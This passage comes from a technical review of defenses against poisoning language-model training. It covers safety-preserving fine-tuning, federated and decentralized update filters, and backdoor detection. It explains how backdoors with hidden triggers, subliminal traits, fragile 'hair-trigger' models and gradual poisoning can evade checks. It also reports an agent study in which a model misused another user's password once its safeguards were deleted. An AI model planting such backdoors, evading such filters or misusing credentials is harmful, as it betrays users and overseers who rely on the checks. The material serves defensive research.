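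Other subspace methods did poorly with 50% poisoned data in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments. SaLoRA, which removes a precomputed safety direction from every training gradient, gave the smaller Qwen model no protection on math problems, with a harm rate of 66%. AsFT, which penalizes changes that point away from a safety direction, kept the harm rate at 35%, but accuracy fell from 17% to 14%. SafeLoRA, which corrects the weights once after training, had almost the same result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a correction of this kind that projects the finished update onto a safety subspace only if the update differs too much from its projection. Like SPARD, it tests before repairing, but it applies to a whole training job.

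### Hardening the model beforehand

A provider can also prepare a model before any customer data arrives. Vaccine shifts the model's activations in the direction that most weakens its safe answers and trains it to give those answers anyway. Booster simulates a training step on harmful data and trains the model to learn less from such a step. Both leave the customer's fine-tuning unchanged, so nothing detects when the protection starts to fail.

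The protection can wear off quickly. Nguyen and colleagues took models hardened with Booster and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs on math data that was 20% poisoned. With 500 examples, or about 625 steps, the harm rate was 1.6%. With 1,500 examples it was 32%, and with 2,500 examples, or about 3,125 steps, it was 44%. Short training runs can therefore make a defense look much stronger than it is. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is also about how defenses against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues.

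Antibody stayed effective longer in the same study. The harm rate stayed below 10% even after 100 passes through the data, or about 6,250 steps, but rose sharply at ten times the normal learning rate. That weakness matters less if the provider controls the learning rate.

Entesari and Fazlyab found that preparing the smaller Qwen model with either Vaccine or Booster led to more harmful answers than ordinary preparation did, at every share of poisoned data they tried. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods and found less harmful content but fewer explicit refusals than with Booster alone. They used only ten test prompts and one run per setting, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

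### Attackers who respond to the defense

In the main tests of SPARD, chance-constrained fine-tuning and Antibody, the attackers didn't adapt to the defense. They took harmful examples from public collections, usually the same ones that supplied the safety data. Nguyen and colleagues found that in earlier work, the datasets for safety training, attack and evaluation even shared examples. They removed the overlap but still drew all three of their datasets from versions of BeaverTails. When they also tried harmful examples from another source, their scores still separated most of these from honest data.

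An attacker who knew the defense could choose kinds of harm that the safety data doesn't cover. SPARD had a 59% harm rate with poorly matched safety examples, which gives some idea of how well such an attack might work.

*MetaDefense* (2025) did test an attacker who adapted to the defense, which checks requests and partial answers while people use the model. The attacker tried to disguise harmful training examples as harmless, and harm rates stayed at or below 0.2%. However, the disguise was superficial and the defense doesn't check training steps, so the result provides little evidence about update filters.

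The main tests also used no backdoors, which might not raise the loss on ordinary safety examples and so might never trigger a correction.

### Why repair instead of rejection?

None of these defenses rejects training steps outright, and rejection seems untested in this experiment. The closest method is SEAL, which learns to rank the customer's examples and trains only on a fixed share from the top of the ranking. In tests by Kim and colleagues on ordinary math data, SEAL reduced successful attacks from 20.8% to 12.8% on one Llama model and made no real difference on a larger one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the right share to keep depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which the provider doesn't know.

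Rejecting whole steps would be difficult here because the harmful examples are spread across many batches. If 10% of the examples are harmful and each batch has ten examples, about 65% of batches contain at least one harmful example. At 50%, almost every batch does. Rejecting all of these batches would also discard most of the harmless data.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) measured the gradients of a safety-trained model and found that harmless and harmful fine-tuning data both pushed it in an unsafe direction. A filter with a fixed reference model might therefore reach its tolerance limit and stop the training even without an attack. SPARD avoids this by restoring lost safety during training.

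Rejecting steps could still be useful for the occasional batch that does far more damage than the rest. Testing this would require a small change to SPARD so that it rejects a step, instead of correcting it, when the safety loss exceeds a second, higher limit. The test would also need a much larger check set than one example.

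## Does checking work when strangers send the updates?

Checking updates works well enough to train a useful model with unvetted contributors. In the largest example, a language model with 72 billion weights, a validator selected participants partly by how much their updates lowered the loss. But an update can lower the loss and still contain a backdoor. The evidence on backdoors comes from smaller experiments, most of which test for one known kind.

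### Training with outside participants

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many participants. Each trains it on their own data and returns only the weight change. The server averages these changes and applies the result:

new model = old model + *η* × average of (local model − old model)

where *η* is the server's learning rate. This lets people train a shared model without handing over their data. Open distributed training uses a similar scheme to pool computing power. The data is usually public, and anyone with suitable hardware can join.

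Accepting updates from strangers gives attackers more power than data poisoning does, because a participant can send any numbers, including ones that no training data would produce. Andreina, Marson and colleagues point out in *BaFFLe* (2020) that one malicious participant can plant a backdoor in a single round. But these updates are also well suited to filtering. Each one arrives separately from a known account, so the server can reject it without losing anyone else's work. Each update also combines many local training steps, which makes its effect easier to measure than that of one batch.

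### Removing the most harmful updates

The simplest method applies Reject on Negative Impact, the early spam filter defense, to whole updates. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the server has a small trusted check set and knows that at most *c* participants are malicious. For each update, it computes the new model with and without that update and calculates

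impact = error rate with the update − error rate without it

It then removes the *c* updates with the largest impact and combines the rest. A second version measures loss instead of the error rate.

The researchers trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 100 simulated devices, 20 of which sent updates designed to raise the error rate. The check set had 100 examples. The server combined the updates with one of three rules meant to resist outliers. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbors. For each weight, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, while the median takes the middle value.

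| Combining rule | No attack | Attack, no removal | Attack, removal by error rate | Attack, removal by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The figures are error rates on test images. The attack in the first row was designed against Krum, and the one in the other two rows was designed against the trimmed mean.

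Removing updates based on loss eliminated the whole effect of the attack under two of the three rules. Removing them based on error rate worked less well, probably because 100 examples are too few to show small changes. With the median, it led to a higher final error rate than removing nothing, and the paper attributes such cases to removing honest updates. Neither method protected Krum, which uses only one update. Removing any other update usually changes nothing, and if the server removes the chosen one, a nearly identical malicious update can take its place.

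The paper also considers going back a few rounds whenever the training error rises unusually, which is close to comparing each model with the previous one. This would not have stopped the attack, because the training error kept falling until the model converged, even with malicious updates in every round. The model ended up much worse than it could have been, but it was never noticeably worse than it had been a few rounds earlier.

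### Ranking updates by how much they help

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, rank updates by a score that needs only one loss measurement per update, plus one for the current model:

score = *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w* − *ηu*) − *ρ*‖*u*‖²

Here *w* stands for the current weights, *u* for a participant's gradient and *L* for the loss on a few trusted examples. The first two terms give the drop in loss, and the last penalizes large gradients. Suppose two gradients each lower the loss by 0.02, but one has length 1 and the other length 10. With *ρ* = 0.0005, the value used in the experiments, their scores are 0.0195 and −0.03. The server drops the *b* gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

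Ranking updates removes the need to choose a tolerance, and it can work with a small check set. Zeno used only four examples per round in most experiments. The server scores every update on the same four, so an unusually hard example affects all the scores in a similar way. It draws the examples after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor an update to them.

The researchers trained an image classifier with 20 workers, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. The faulty workers trained on wrong labels in one experiment and sent reversed gradients in another. With 8 workers using wrong labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum. With 12, it did much better than Krum, the median or plain averaging. When 12 workers sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method that kept the training from collapsing. Krum and the median need an honest majority, while Zeno needs only one honest worker, as long as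 *b* is at least the number of faulty workers.

The proof relies on the fact that the third-best update overall, for example, must score at least as well as the third-best honest update. A malicious update that survives must therefore look about as useful as an honest one. This is a good defense against indiscriminate poisoning, but it doesn't limit behavior that the trusted examples don't test. The guarantee also weakens when honest workers have different data, since the lowest-ranked updates may then come from honest workers whose data is unusual.

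### Letting participants vote on the new model

Both methods require the server to see each update. But updates can leak private training data, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that reveals only the combined update. The server then can't test each participant's update separately.

BaFFLe tests the combined model instead. In each round, the server sends the new model to a random group of participants, who run it on their own private data. Each participant counts the model's errors in each class and compares them with the errors of recently accepted models. If the error rates have changed by more than they normally do between rounds, the participant votes to reject the model. If enough participants vote to reject, the server discards the new model and keeps the old one. BaFFLe is an update filter whose check set is spread across many participants.

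The method relies on side effects. Teaching a classifier to mislabel certain images tends to change its mistakes on one or a few classes, even when the validators have none of those images. An attacker can adjust the update until these side effects disappear on the attacker's own data, but can't test it on anyone else's data.

On two image datasets, Andreina and colleagues detected up to 100% of the backdoor attacks, with a false alarm rate below 5%. None of the validators had examples of the backdoor. Detection stayed high against attackers who knew the defense and tested their updates on their own data first.

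The benchmark attack made a large change in a single round by replacing the shared model with a backdoored one. A backdoor that grew over many rounds would probably have smaller side effects in each, and it might gradually shift the standard of comparison. As with rejected batches, an attacker who got into every round could stop the training. Malicious voters could do the same by rejecting good models, so BaFFLe assumes that most participants in each round are honest.

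### Checking an update without seeing it

Cryptography can also check individual updates while keeping them secret. The system in *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) combines two techniques.

The first is secret sharing. Suppose a participant hides the number 5 by picking a random line that starts at 5, such as 5 + 3*x*, and giving three other participants its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them could work out the line and find the 5, but one alone could learn nothing about it. A second participant hides the number 2 with the line 2 + *x* and sends out 3, 4 and 5. Each recipient adds the two values they hold, which gives 11, 15 and 19. These lie on the line 7 + 4*x*, so the group can recover the total, 7, without learning either number.

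The second is a proof that the hidden update follows a public rule, such as a limit on the update's size. The other participants check the proof using their shares and add up only the updates that pass. The server can remove an invalid update and continue with the rest, so one bad participant can't force it to abandon the round.

With 100 participants and 10% poisoning, EIFFeL trained a handwritten-digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without poisoning. Each round took 2.4 seconds.

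A size limit restricts how far one participant can move the model, but not in which direction. If no update may be longer than *r*, ten malicious participants out of 100 can still shift the average by *r*/10 in every round. EIFFeL can also enforce more complicated rules, including some that estimate an update's effect. But the rule and its parameters have to be public, so it can't use a secret check set. Proving how a large language model behaves on thousands of prompts would presumably take far too much computation.

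### Gauntlet

Gauntlet, the system described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, applies loss tests to language models and pays participants for useful work. Anyone can register through a blockchain, with whatever hardware they have. In each round, participants publish their pseudo-gradients, and a validator tests some of them:

LossScore = *L*(*w*, *D*) − *L*(*w* − *β*Δ, *D*)

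where *w* stands for the current weights, Δ for the pseudo-gradient and *D* for a random sample of training text. A positive score means that the contribution lowered the loss. The validator uses a step length *β* smaller than the actual learning rate, because one participant's pseudo-gradient is noisier than the average of many. Longer test steps raised the loss more often and gave less consistent rankings.

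Even so, a participant doing the same thing in two consecutive rounds could get very different scores. The order of participants within a round was more reliable, so the validator ranks the participants it tests and uses the ranking to update a long-term rating for each. The rating system, OpenSkill, was designed for multiplayer games, where players also have to be compared after facing different opponents.

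A good rating doesn't prove that a participant did any work. Pseudo-gradients are public, so someone could copy another participant's, or submit the same one from several accounts. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant a particular portion of text to train on. The validator calculates LossScore twice, once on this assigned text and once on random text, and updates a running average:

*μ* ← *γμ* + (1 − *γ*) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

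where *γ* is between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly the average changes. Training usually helps most on the text it used, so an honest participant's *μ* rises toward 1. A copied pseudo-gradient has no special advantage on the copier's assigned text. The sign is then positive about as often as negative, and *μ* stays near 0. The final score is

score = *μ* × rating

so copying earns very little.

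The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group to confirm that each submission arrived on time and in the right format, and that the participant's copy of the model is no more than about three steps out of date. Every failure multiplies *μ* by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value.

Each participant's payment is proportional to the square of how far their score is above the lowest score. If two participants are 4 and 2 points above the lowest, the first earns four times as much as the second. This is meant to make one strong account more profitable than several weak ones, so participants have less reason to open many accounts.

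### Most accepted updates go untested

In Gauntlet's first large run, participants trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Each round, the system ran a loss test on five participants and averaged the pseudo-gradients of the 15 with the highest scores, so at least ten of those pseudo-gradients entered the model without a loss test. Unlike an update filter, Gauntlet mostly relies on a contributor's record.

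This lets a participant with a good record do harm. The remaining risks the paper names are "peers whose malicious behavior is not detected by the incentive mechanism" and "a single bad value sent before the peer can be downweighted", such as an enormous pseudo-gradient that ruins the average even if the system includes it only once.

Gauntlet reduces the second risk by scaling all pseudo-gradients to the same length. Suppose a model has one weight, 14 participants each send 0.1 and the fifteenth sends −10. The plain average is about −0.57, so the fifteenth participant outweighs everyone else. After scaling, there are fourteen 1s and one −1, which average 0.87. The software then keeps only the sign of the average for each weight and moves every weight by the learning rate. According to the paper, scaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty and malicious participants and did not slow training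 in simulations where everyone cooperated.

Scaling doesn't help against a harmful update of ordinary size, and taking the sign may even increase that update's influence on some weights. When the honest contributions to a weight nearly cancel out, one participant can decide which way the weight moves, and the weight still moves by the full amount.

The finished model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps. On three standard tests of common sense and basic science, it scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2%, while the ordinary model scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because participants could process as much text as they liked. The paper estimates that they processed 100 to 200 billion tokens in total, compared with 120 billion for the ordinary model.

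Separate simulations tested whether the rating could be used to recognize unusual participants. It rose for one who trained on twice as much text and fell for one who was three rounds behind, though neither was trying to do harm.

### Scaling up to 72 billion weights

Covenant-72B is 60 times larger than that first model, and its participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, 24.4 participants submitted a pseudo-gradient each round, and Gauntlet included 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different accounts contributed during the run. Gauntlet left out submissions that failed its checks, seemed low-quality or looked copied. Lidin and colleagues do not say how many of these, if any, were deliberate attacks.

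The model did about as well as two older models of similar size that companies or research groups had trained in ordinary data centers. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.5% for LLM360 K2 and 65.6% for Llama 2, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2. Differences in data and training methods make it hard to say what caused these gaps.

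The run is good evidence that unvetted contributors can train a useful language model, at least when most of them want to be paid for useful work. It's weak evidence of resistance to poisoning, because nobody knows how many participants attacked the model. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which may have kept attackers away.

The benchmarks also provide almost no evidence about backdoors, and neither do Gauntlet's own tests. A participant who trained properly on the assigned text but added a few poisoned documents would still lower the loss on random text, and lower it more on the assigned text. With about 17 contributors per round, that participant would supply roughly 6% of each combined update.

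### Looking for backdoors in a neighbor's update

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors directly. Participants fine-tune the same language model with LoRA, without a central server. They send their added weights (called an adapter) to a few neighbors and average the adapters they receive with their own. The backdoor makes the model refuse any request that contains a certain word.

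The main experiments had 16 participants with three neighbors each, one attacker, and 24 rounds of training. Without a defense, the attacker's neighbors ended up refusing 48–63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and dataset. The backdoor also spread to participants who had no contact with the attacker, because honest neighbors passed it on. In one setting, refusals stayed near their normal level for about twelve rounds and then rose sharply, so even someone who knew the trigger and tested the averaged models would have noticed little in the first half of the run.

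The defense, CHORUS, tests each incoming adapter in two ways before averaging. In the first test, the tester puts a few example conversations in the prompt, including one where the model refuses a request containing a rare word the tester chose, and then sends a new request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the tester's word is not the attacker's. If the adapter refuses on more than 25% of 30 such prompts, the tester votes to reject it. The adapter is rejected if a majority of the participants who received it vote that way.

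Surprisingly, the test works even if whoever runs it doesn't know the trigger. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the rare word with "the", and the attacker's adapter still refused 60% of prompts, compared with 6.7% for a clean adapter. The test apparently detects a general tendency to copy refusals.

The second test looks for a memorized sentence. The tester collects phrases that the adapter produces repeatedly, then measures how much more probable each phrase *y* becomes when the prompt already contains it:

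*M*(*y*) = average of [log *p*(*y* | prompt with *y*) − log *p*(*y* | prompt without *y*)]

where *p* is the probability the model gives to *y*, and the logarithms are divided by the number of tokens in *y*. For most sentences the increase is large. For a memorized sentence it's close to zero, because the sentence was already probable. CHORUS rejects the adapter if its *M* is less than a tenth of the tester's own. In one case, showing the attacker's refusal sentence gave *M* = 1.07 for the tester's adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's.

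Across two language models and two datasets, CHORUS rejected every backdoored adapter in every round and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. The refusal rate among the attacker's neighbors stayed at or below 2.2%, about the same as when the researchers removed the attacker. AlignIns, which looks for adapters pointing in unusual directions, wrongly rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed 3–25% of the attacker's.

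In one of these settings, each test alone caught only 90–92% of the attacker's adapters. The first test became less sensitive as the attacker's adapter memorized the backdoor, and the second test needed a few rounds to collect phrases. Both tests generate a lot of text, so training took three to four times as long.

Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the testers' words and trained the adapter not to copy refusals. By round 15, the adapter refused at most 17% of one tester's prompts, few enough that it would have passed the first test. The second test still caught it, but this was a single run, and the attacker did not try to evade the second test.

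The results are stronger than for any loss-based method here, but CHORUS is designed to detect a particular kind of backdoor. Its first test counts refusals, and its second works only if there is a fixed sentence to find. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code, with different wording each time, would probably evade both tests. Other research concerns the theoretical limits on detecting backdoors of any kind.

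### When participants send answers instead of weights

In decentralized reinforcement learning, participants often generate answers to math or programming questions, share them as text, and each train their own model on the collected answers. Rejecting an answer is therefore more like screening data than filtering updates, but participants still have to decide whose contributions to trust.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a common method that rewards an answer if its format and final result are correct. The reward applies to the entire answer, so the model also learns any unwanted content that comes with a correct result. A loss test has the same weakness, because a contribution can be both useful and harmful.

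The experiments trained three honest models with 1.5 billion weights together with one malicious participant, and tested four attacks and two defenses. The first defense is a probability check, in which each participant runs the received text through their own model and rejects the text if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. The second defense uses another language model, with 14 billion weights, to label malicious answers, which then get no reward.

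| What the attack teaches | Effect without a defense | Probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 training steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Loading an outside code library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false equation | In about 90% of relevant answers | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after about 50 steps |
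| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The probability check takes little computation, but it assumes that all participants have the same model. It also fails when the honest model could plausibly have written the bad text. The attacker's long answers passed easily because they came from the trained model. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter version for the future, in which participants share their random seeds and others regenerate the text exactly. This would catch any answer that the shared model did not produce by the agreed procedure.

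The judge can work with different models, but in a separate test it accepted only 75% of honest, high-quality solutions. It also accepted 1.5% of answers with the false equation and 3.8% of those with the irrelevant phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also 37% of answers with the irrelevant phrase, possibly because it focused on the math. Letting each model judge the answers it would train on worked poorly. None of the attackers tried to evade the defenses, for instance by adding text designed to make the judge approve an answer.

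## Which poisoning can pass every check?

Poisoning can pass every check if its damage appears only on inputs that the filter doesn't test, if each step does too little damage to measure, or if the damage stays hidden until a later update. A filter can also accept the loss of one safeguard because another still prevents the harm. An attacker who can't get poison accepted may still be able to stop the model from learning by provoking rejections. Developers have partial remedies for all of these problems, but most remedies require more work to check updates or block some useful training.

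### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A backdoored model gives normal results on any check set that lacks the trigger, much as StingRay left overall performance almost unchanged. A backdoor also needs very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes training language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, with added documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

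That model trained on 260 billion tokens, or 65,000 batches if each held 4 million tokens. Nearly every poisoned document would then land in a different batch and make up about 0.04% of it. Even a tester who knew the trigger would probably measure no change after a training step on one such batch.

A filter wouldn't have to catch every poisoned document. Since 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor, rejecting 60% of the 250 might have prevented it. But an attacker who expected this could send 625 documents and still get 250 accepted.

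The same researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained without poison. It also mostly refused when the prompt contained a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who guessed almost correctly would usually see no sign of the poisoning. Trying every possible trigger would be impractical, because three words chosen from a list of 10,000 can form a trillion phrases.

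The training data narrows the search, because the trigger has to appear in it. A filter could insert phrases from each new batch into its check prompts. If a batch contains 2,400 documents, testing one phrase from each on 100 requests of 100 tokens would take about twice as much compute as the training step, but a typical document contains more than a thousand phrases. The test would also find nothing until the model had learned the backdoor, and by then the filter would have accepted most of the poison.

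Further training on trusted data is simpler. In experiments with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, this training slowly weakened the backdoor over more than 1,700 steps. The speed varied with how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. The researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows the main training.

### What cryptography says about detection

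Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants by slightly altering any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

Their most general result applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If nobody can forge the signatures, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so a larger check set doesn't help.

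That result covers black-box tests. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can go undetected by a tester who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and manipulates only its random numbers. The proofs rely on the unproven assumption that two mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other concerns finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

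In all of these results, the attacker does the training, which gives far more control than contributing data does. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces. The theorems therefore matter more to a developer who starts from someone else's model than to one who trains on strangers' text.

They discuss three replies:

- The company can prove that it ran the agreed training method, using random numbers that the customer supplied or can verify. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it doesn't help a customer who also relies on the company to choose the method.
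- The customer can train the model further. But an attacker can build the signature-based backdoor so that it survives this.
- The customer can add random noise to every input, which disrupts the small alterations that activate the backdoor. This works only if the customer knows how large those alterations can be, and enough noise to disrupt large ones could make the model useless.

### Harm that arrives gradually

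The classic example of gradual poisoning is the network attack detector mentioned earlier, which retrains every week. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed that attackers could mislead it by adding traffic, and proposed a more robust version. Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives a fuller account.

Before the poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of attacks. When the attacker increased traffic on the targeted links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks. Achieving the same effect in a single week would have required an increase of about 18%. The detector removed only about 5% of the added traffic from its training data, because training on each poisoned week changed what it classified as normal. These results come from simulated traffic with stable patterns. On six months of real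 traffic, the detector often performed poorly even without an attack.

The robust version, also called Antidote, is less sensitive to extreme values. After the poison had grown by 2% a week for ten weeks, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of attacks, while the original missed more than half. When the poison grew faster, Antidote's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the added traffic had become unusual enough for the detector to remove more of it. On clean data, Antidote did slightly worse than the original. Nelson left open how well it would resist an attack designed against it.

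The corresponding remedy for an update filter is a fixed reference model, which stops the slow drift calculated earlier. But honest data also changes over time, so a filter that holds a model to last year's behavior may reject updates that correctly reflect changes since then.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Poison can also be spread so thinly that no single example looks harmful. In 2025, researchers described an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a language model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a second model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats.

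Screening the data would find nothing wrong with those numbers. An update filter could detect the new preference, but only if its tests included questions about animals that were worded in the right way.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers. At the same training settings, it did so in 13% of answers with an empty prompt and 1% with Qwen's standard prompt, compared with a baseline of about 9%. A check set that used Qwen's standard prompt would have missed the change.

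The obvious remedy is to run the checks with every system prompt that appears in the training data or that users will encounter. Checking with ten prompts takes ten times as much compute as checking with one.

Another option is to avoid LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights, which takes more memory. They consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass on traits dependably. However, the 2025 researchers also found the effect in GPT models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply.

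### Damage that waits for the next update

Two models can give identical outputs and still respond very differently to training. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by *w*₁ · *w*₂. With weights of either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), the product is 1 and the model returns every input unchanged, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two versions.

Now train each version for one step on the input 1 with a target of 0.9. The loss is ½(output − 0.9)² and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is 0.1, so each weight falls by 0.1 × 0.1 times the other weight:

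(1, 1) → (0.99, 0.99), with an output of about 0.98

(10, 0.1) → (9.999, 0), with an output of 0

The first version moves slightly toward the target. The second now returns 0 for every input.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Under mild conditions, for any training batch and any forbidden answer to some input, a well-behaved network has a counterpart that gives the same output for every input but gives the forbidden answer after one training step on that batch. Black-box tests before that step can't distinguish the two networks, however many inputs the tests cover.

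The proof applies to a network whose last layer has been rewritten as a product of two matrices, much like *w*₁ · *w*₂. Only those two matrices are trained, with a squared loss. The proof assumes that the batch produces some error, and it excludes a few special cases. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a network can conceal may grow in proportion to its number of hidden units.

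Bakman and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way by preparing two "fragile" models that passed safety tests but were meant to fail after one update on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the share of safe answers to 500 harmful requests.

| | Llama, 3 billion weights | Fragile Llama | Mistral, 7 billion weights | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
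| After one step on the 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| After one step on similar examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| After one step on another set of general instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| After one step on math problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model gave more safe answers than the original, so a developer choosing by this test would have picked the fragile one. The failure also occurred with harmless instructions that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the models. Math problems had much less effect.

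The researchers fully controlled these models' training, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such fragility. It is an open question whether someone could cause it in a language model by contributing data. There is a precedent in image classification, where *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single step on a clean batch cut accuracy from 82% to 28% after many poisoned steps with steady accuracy. The attacker could follow the model's state throughout, which someone who publishes text on the web cannot do.

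The theorem concerns tests run before an update, but an update filter tests the model again afterward. Bakman and colleagues did not test such a filter, so what follows is inference. In the two-weight example, the filter would detect that the output had dropped from 1 to 0 and reject the update. It could do the same for a language model if its checks covered the behavior that changed.

Rejecting the step doesn't repair the model, however. The filter restores the fragile weights, and the next harmless batch may cause the same failure. If most batches cause it, training stops even though the data is fine. If the developer then releases the last accepted model, it still passes every black-box test, and a customer who fine-tunes it may trigger the damage.

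A smaller step may help. With a learning rate of 0.01, the (10, 0.1) version moves almost exactly to the target of 0.9. But in a large model, several small steps might do the same damage as one large step. White-box checks can also give a warning, because the gradient of the (10, 0.1) version is about seven times as long as that of the (1, 1) version, although their outputs and errors are the same.

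The most direct remedy is a rehearsal, in which the developer trains copies of the model for a step or more on several kinds of harmless data and runs the safety checks on each copy. Doing this before a release takes little compute, but running five one-step rehearsals after every training step would make training take about six times as much compute, not counting the checks. A rehearsal also tests only the kinds of data it uses, so one that used only math problems would have missed most of the fragility in the table.

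### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

When two safeguards prevent the same harm, removing one may change nothing that a test can measure. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) examines how acceptance gates handle this case. The gates in the study accepted or rejected edits to an AI agent's written instructions while the model's weights stayed fixed, so the study is related to update filtering but does not test it directly.

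In one of their two simulated environments, an agent did tasks in apps such as Gmail and sometimes found another user's password in its notes. Four written rules discouraged it from using that password, and two of them were each enough alone. The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of rules and called a combination protected if harm occurred in at most 5% of runs. A protected combination's margin was the smallest number of rules that had to be deleted to leave it unprotected. The full set of four rules had a margin of 2.

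They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of the loops, every proposed edit deleted one safeguard. This tested the acceptance rules but gives little evidence of how often real systems propose such edits. When the remaining safeguards still protected the agent, a deletion caused new harm in 1.6% of runs. A typical batch of 40 tasks contained four that could reveal this harm, so an acceptance rule would have detected it about 6% of the time.

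The next table gives results for five gates, with six loops each. The last column shows how often a weaker model misused a password when it followed the final instructions.

| The gate accepts an edit if | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks, with no new harm in about 4 tests | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
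| It solves more tasks, with little harm and none new in 120 tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks, and would stay protected if any one rule failed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| The improvement is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The gate with 120 harm tests kept every agent safe under the original model, but it let spare safeguards disappear. The weaker model relied mainly on one rule, so it misused passwords when that rule was gone. Stronger models mostly avoided the harm anyway. The weaker model also solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks, so few people would use it for this work.

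Requiring statistical significance worked well here because the rules barely affected the agent's success. It worked less well in the other environment, where some safeguards made tasks harder to finish. Deleting those safeguards did improve the agent's success, and larger batches made the improvement more likely to pass the significance test. When one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six loops stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks but lost protection with batches of 40.

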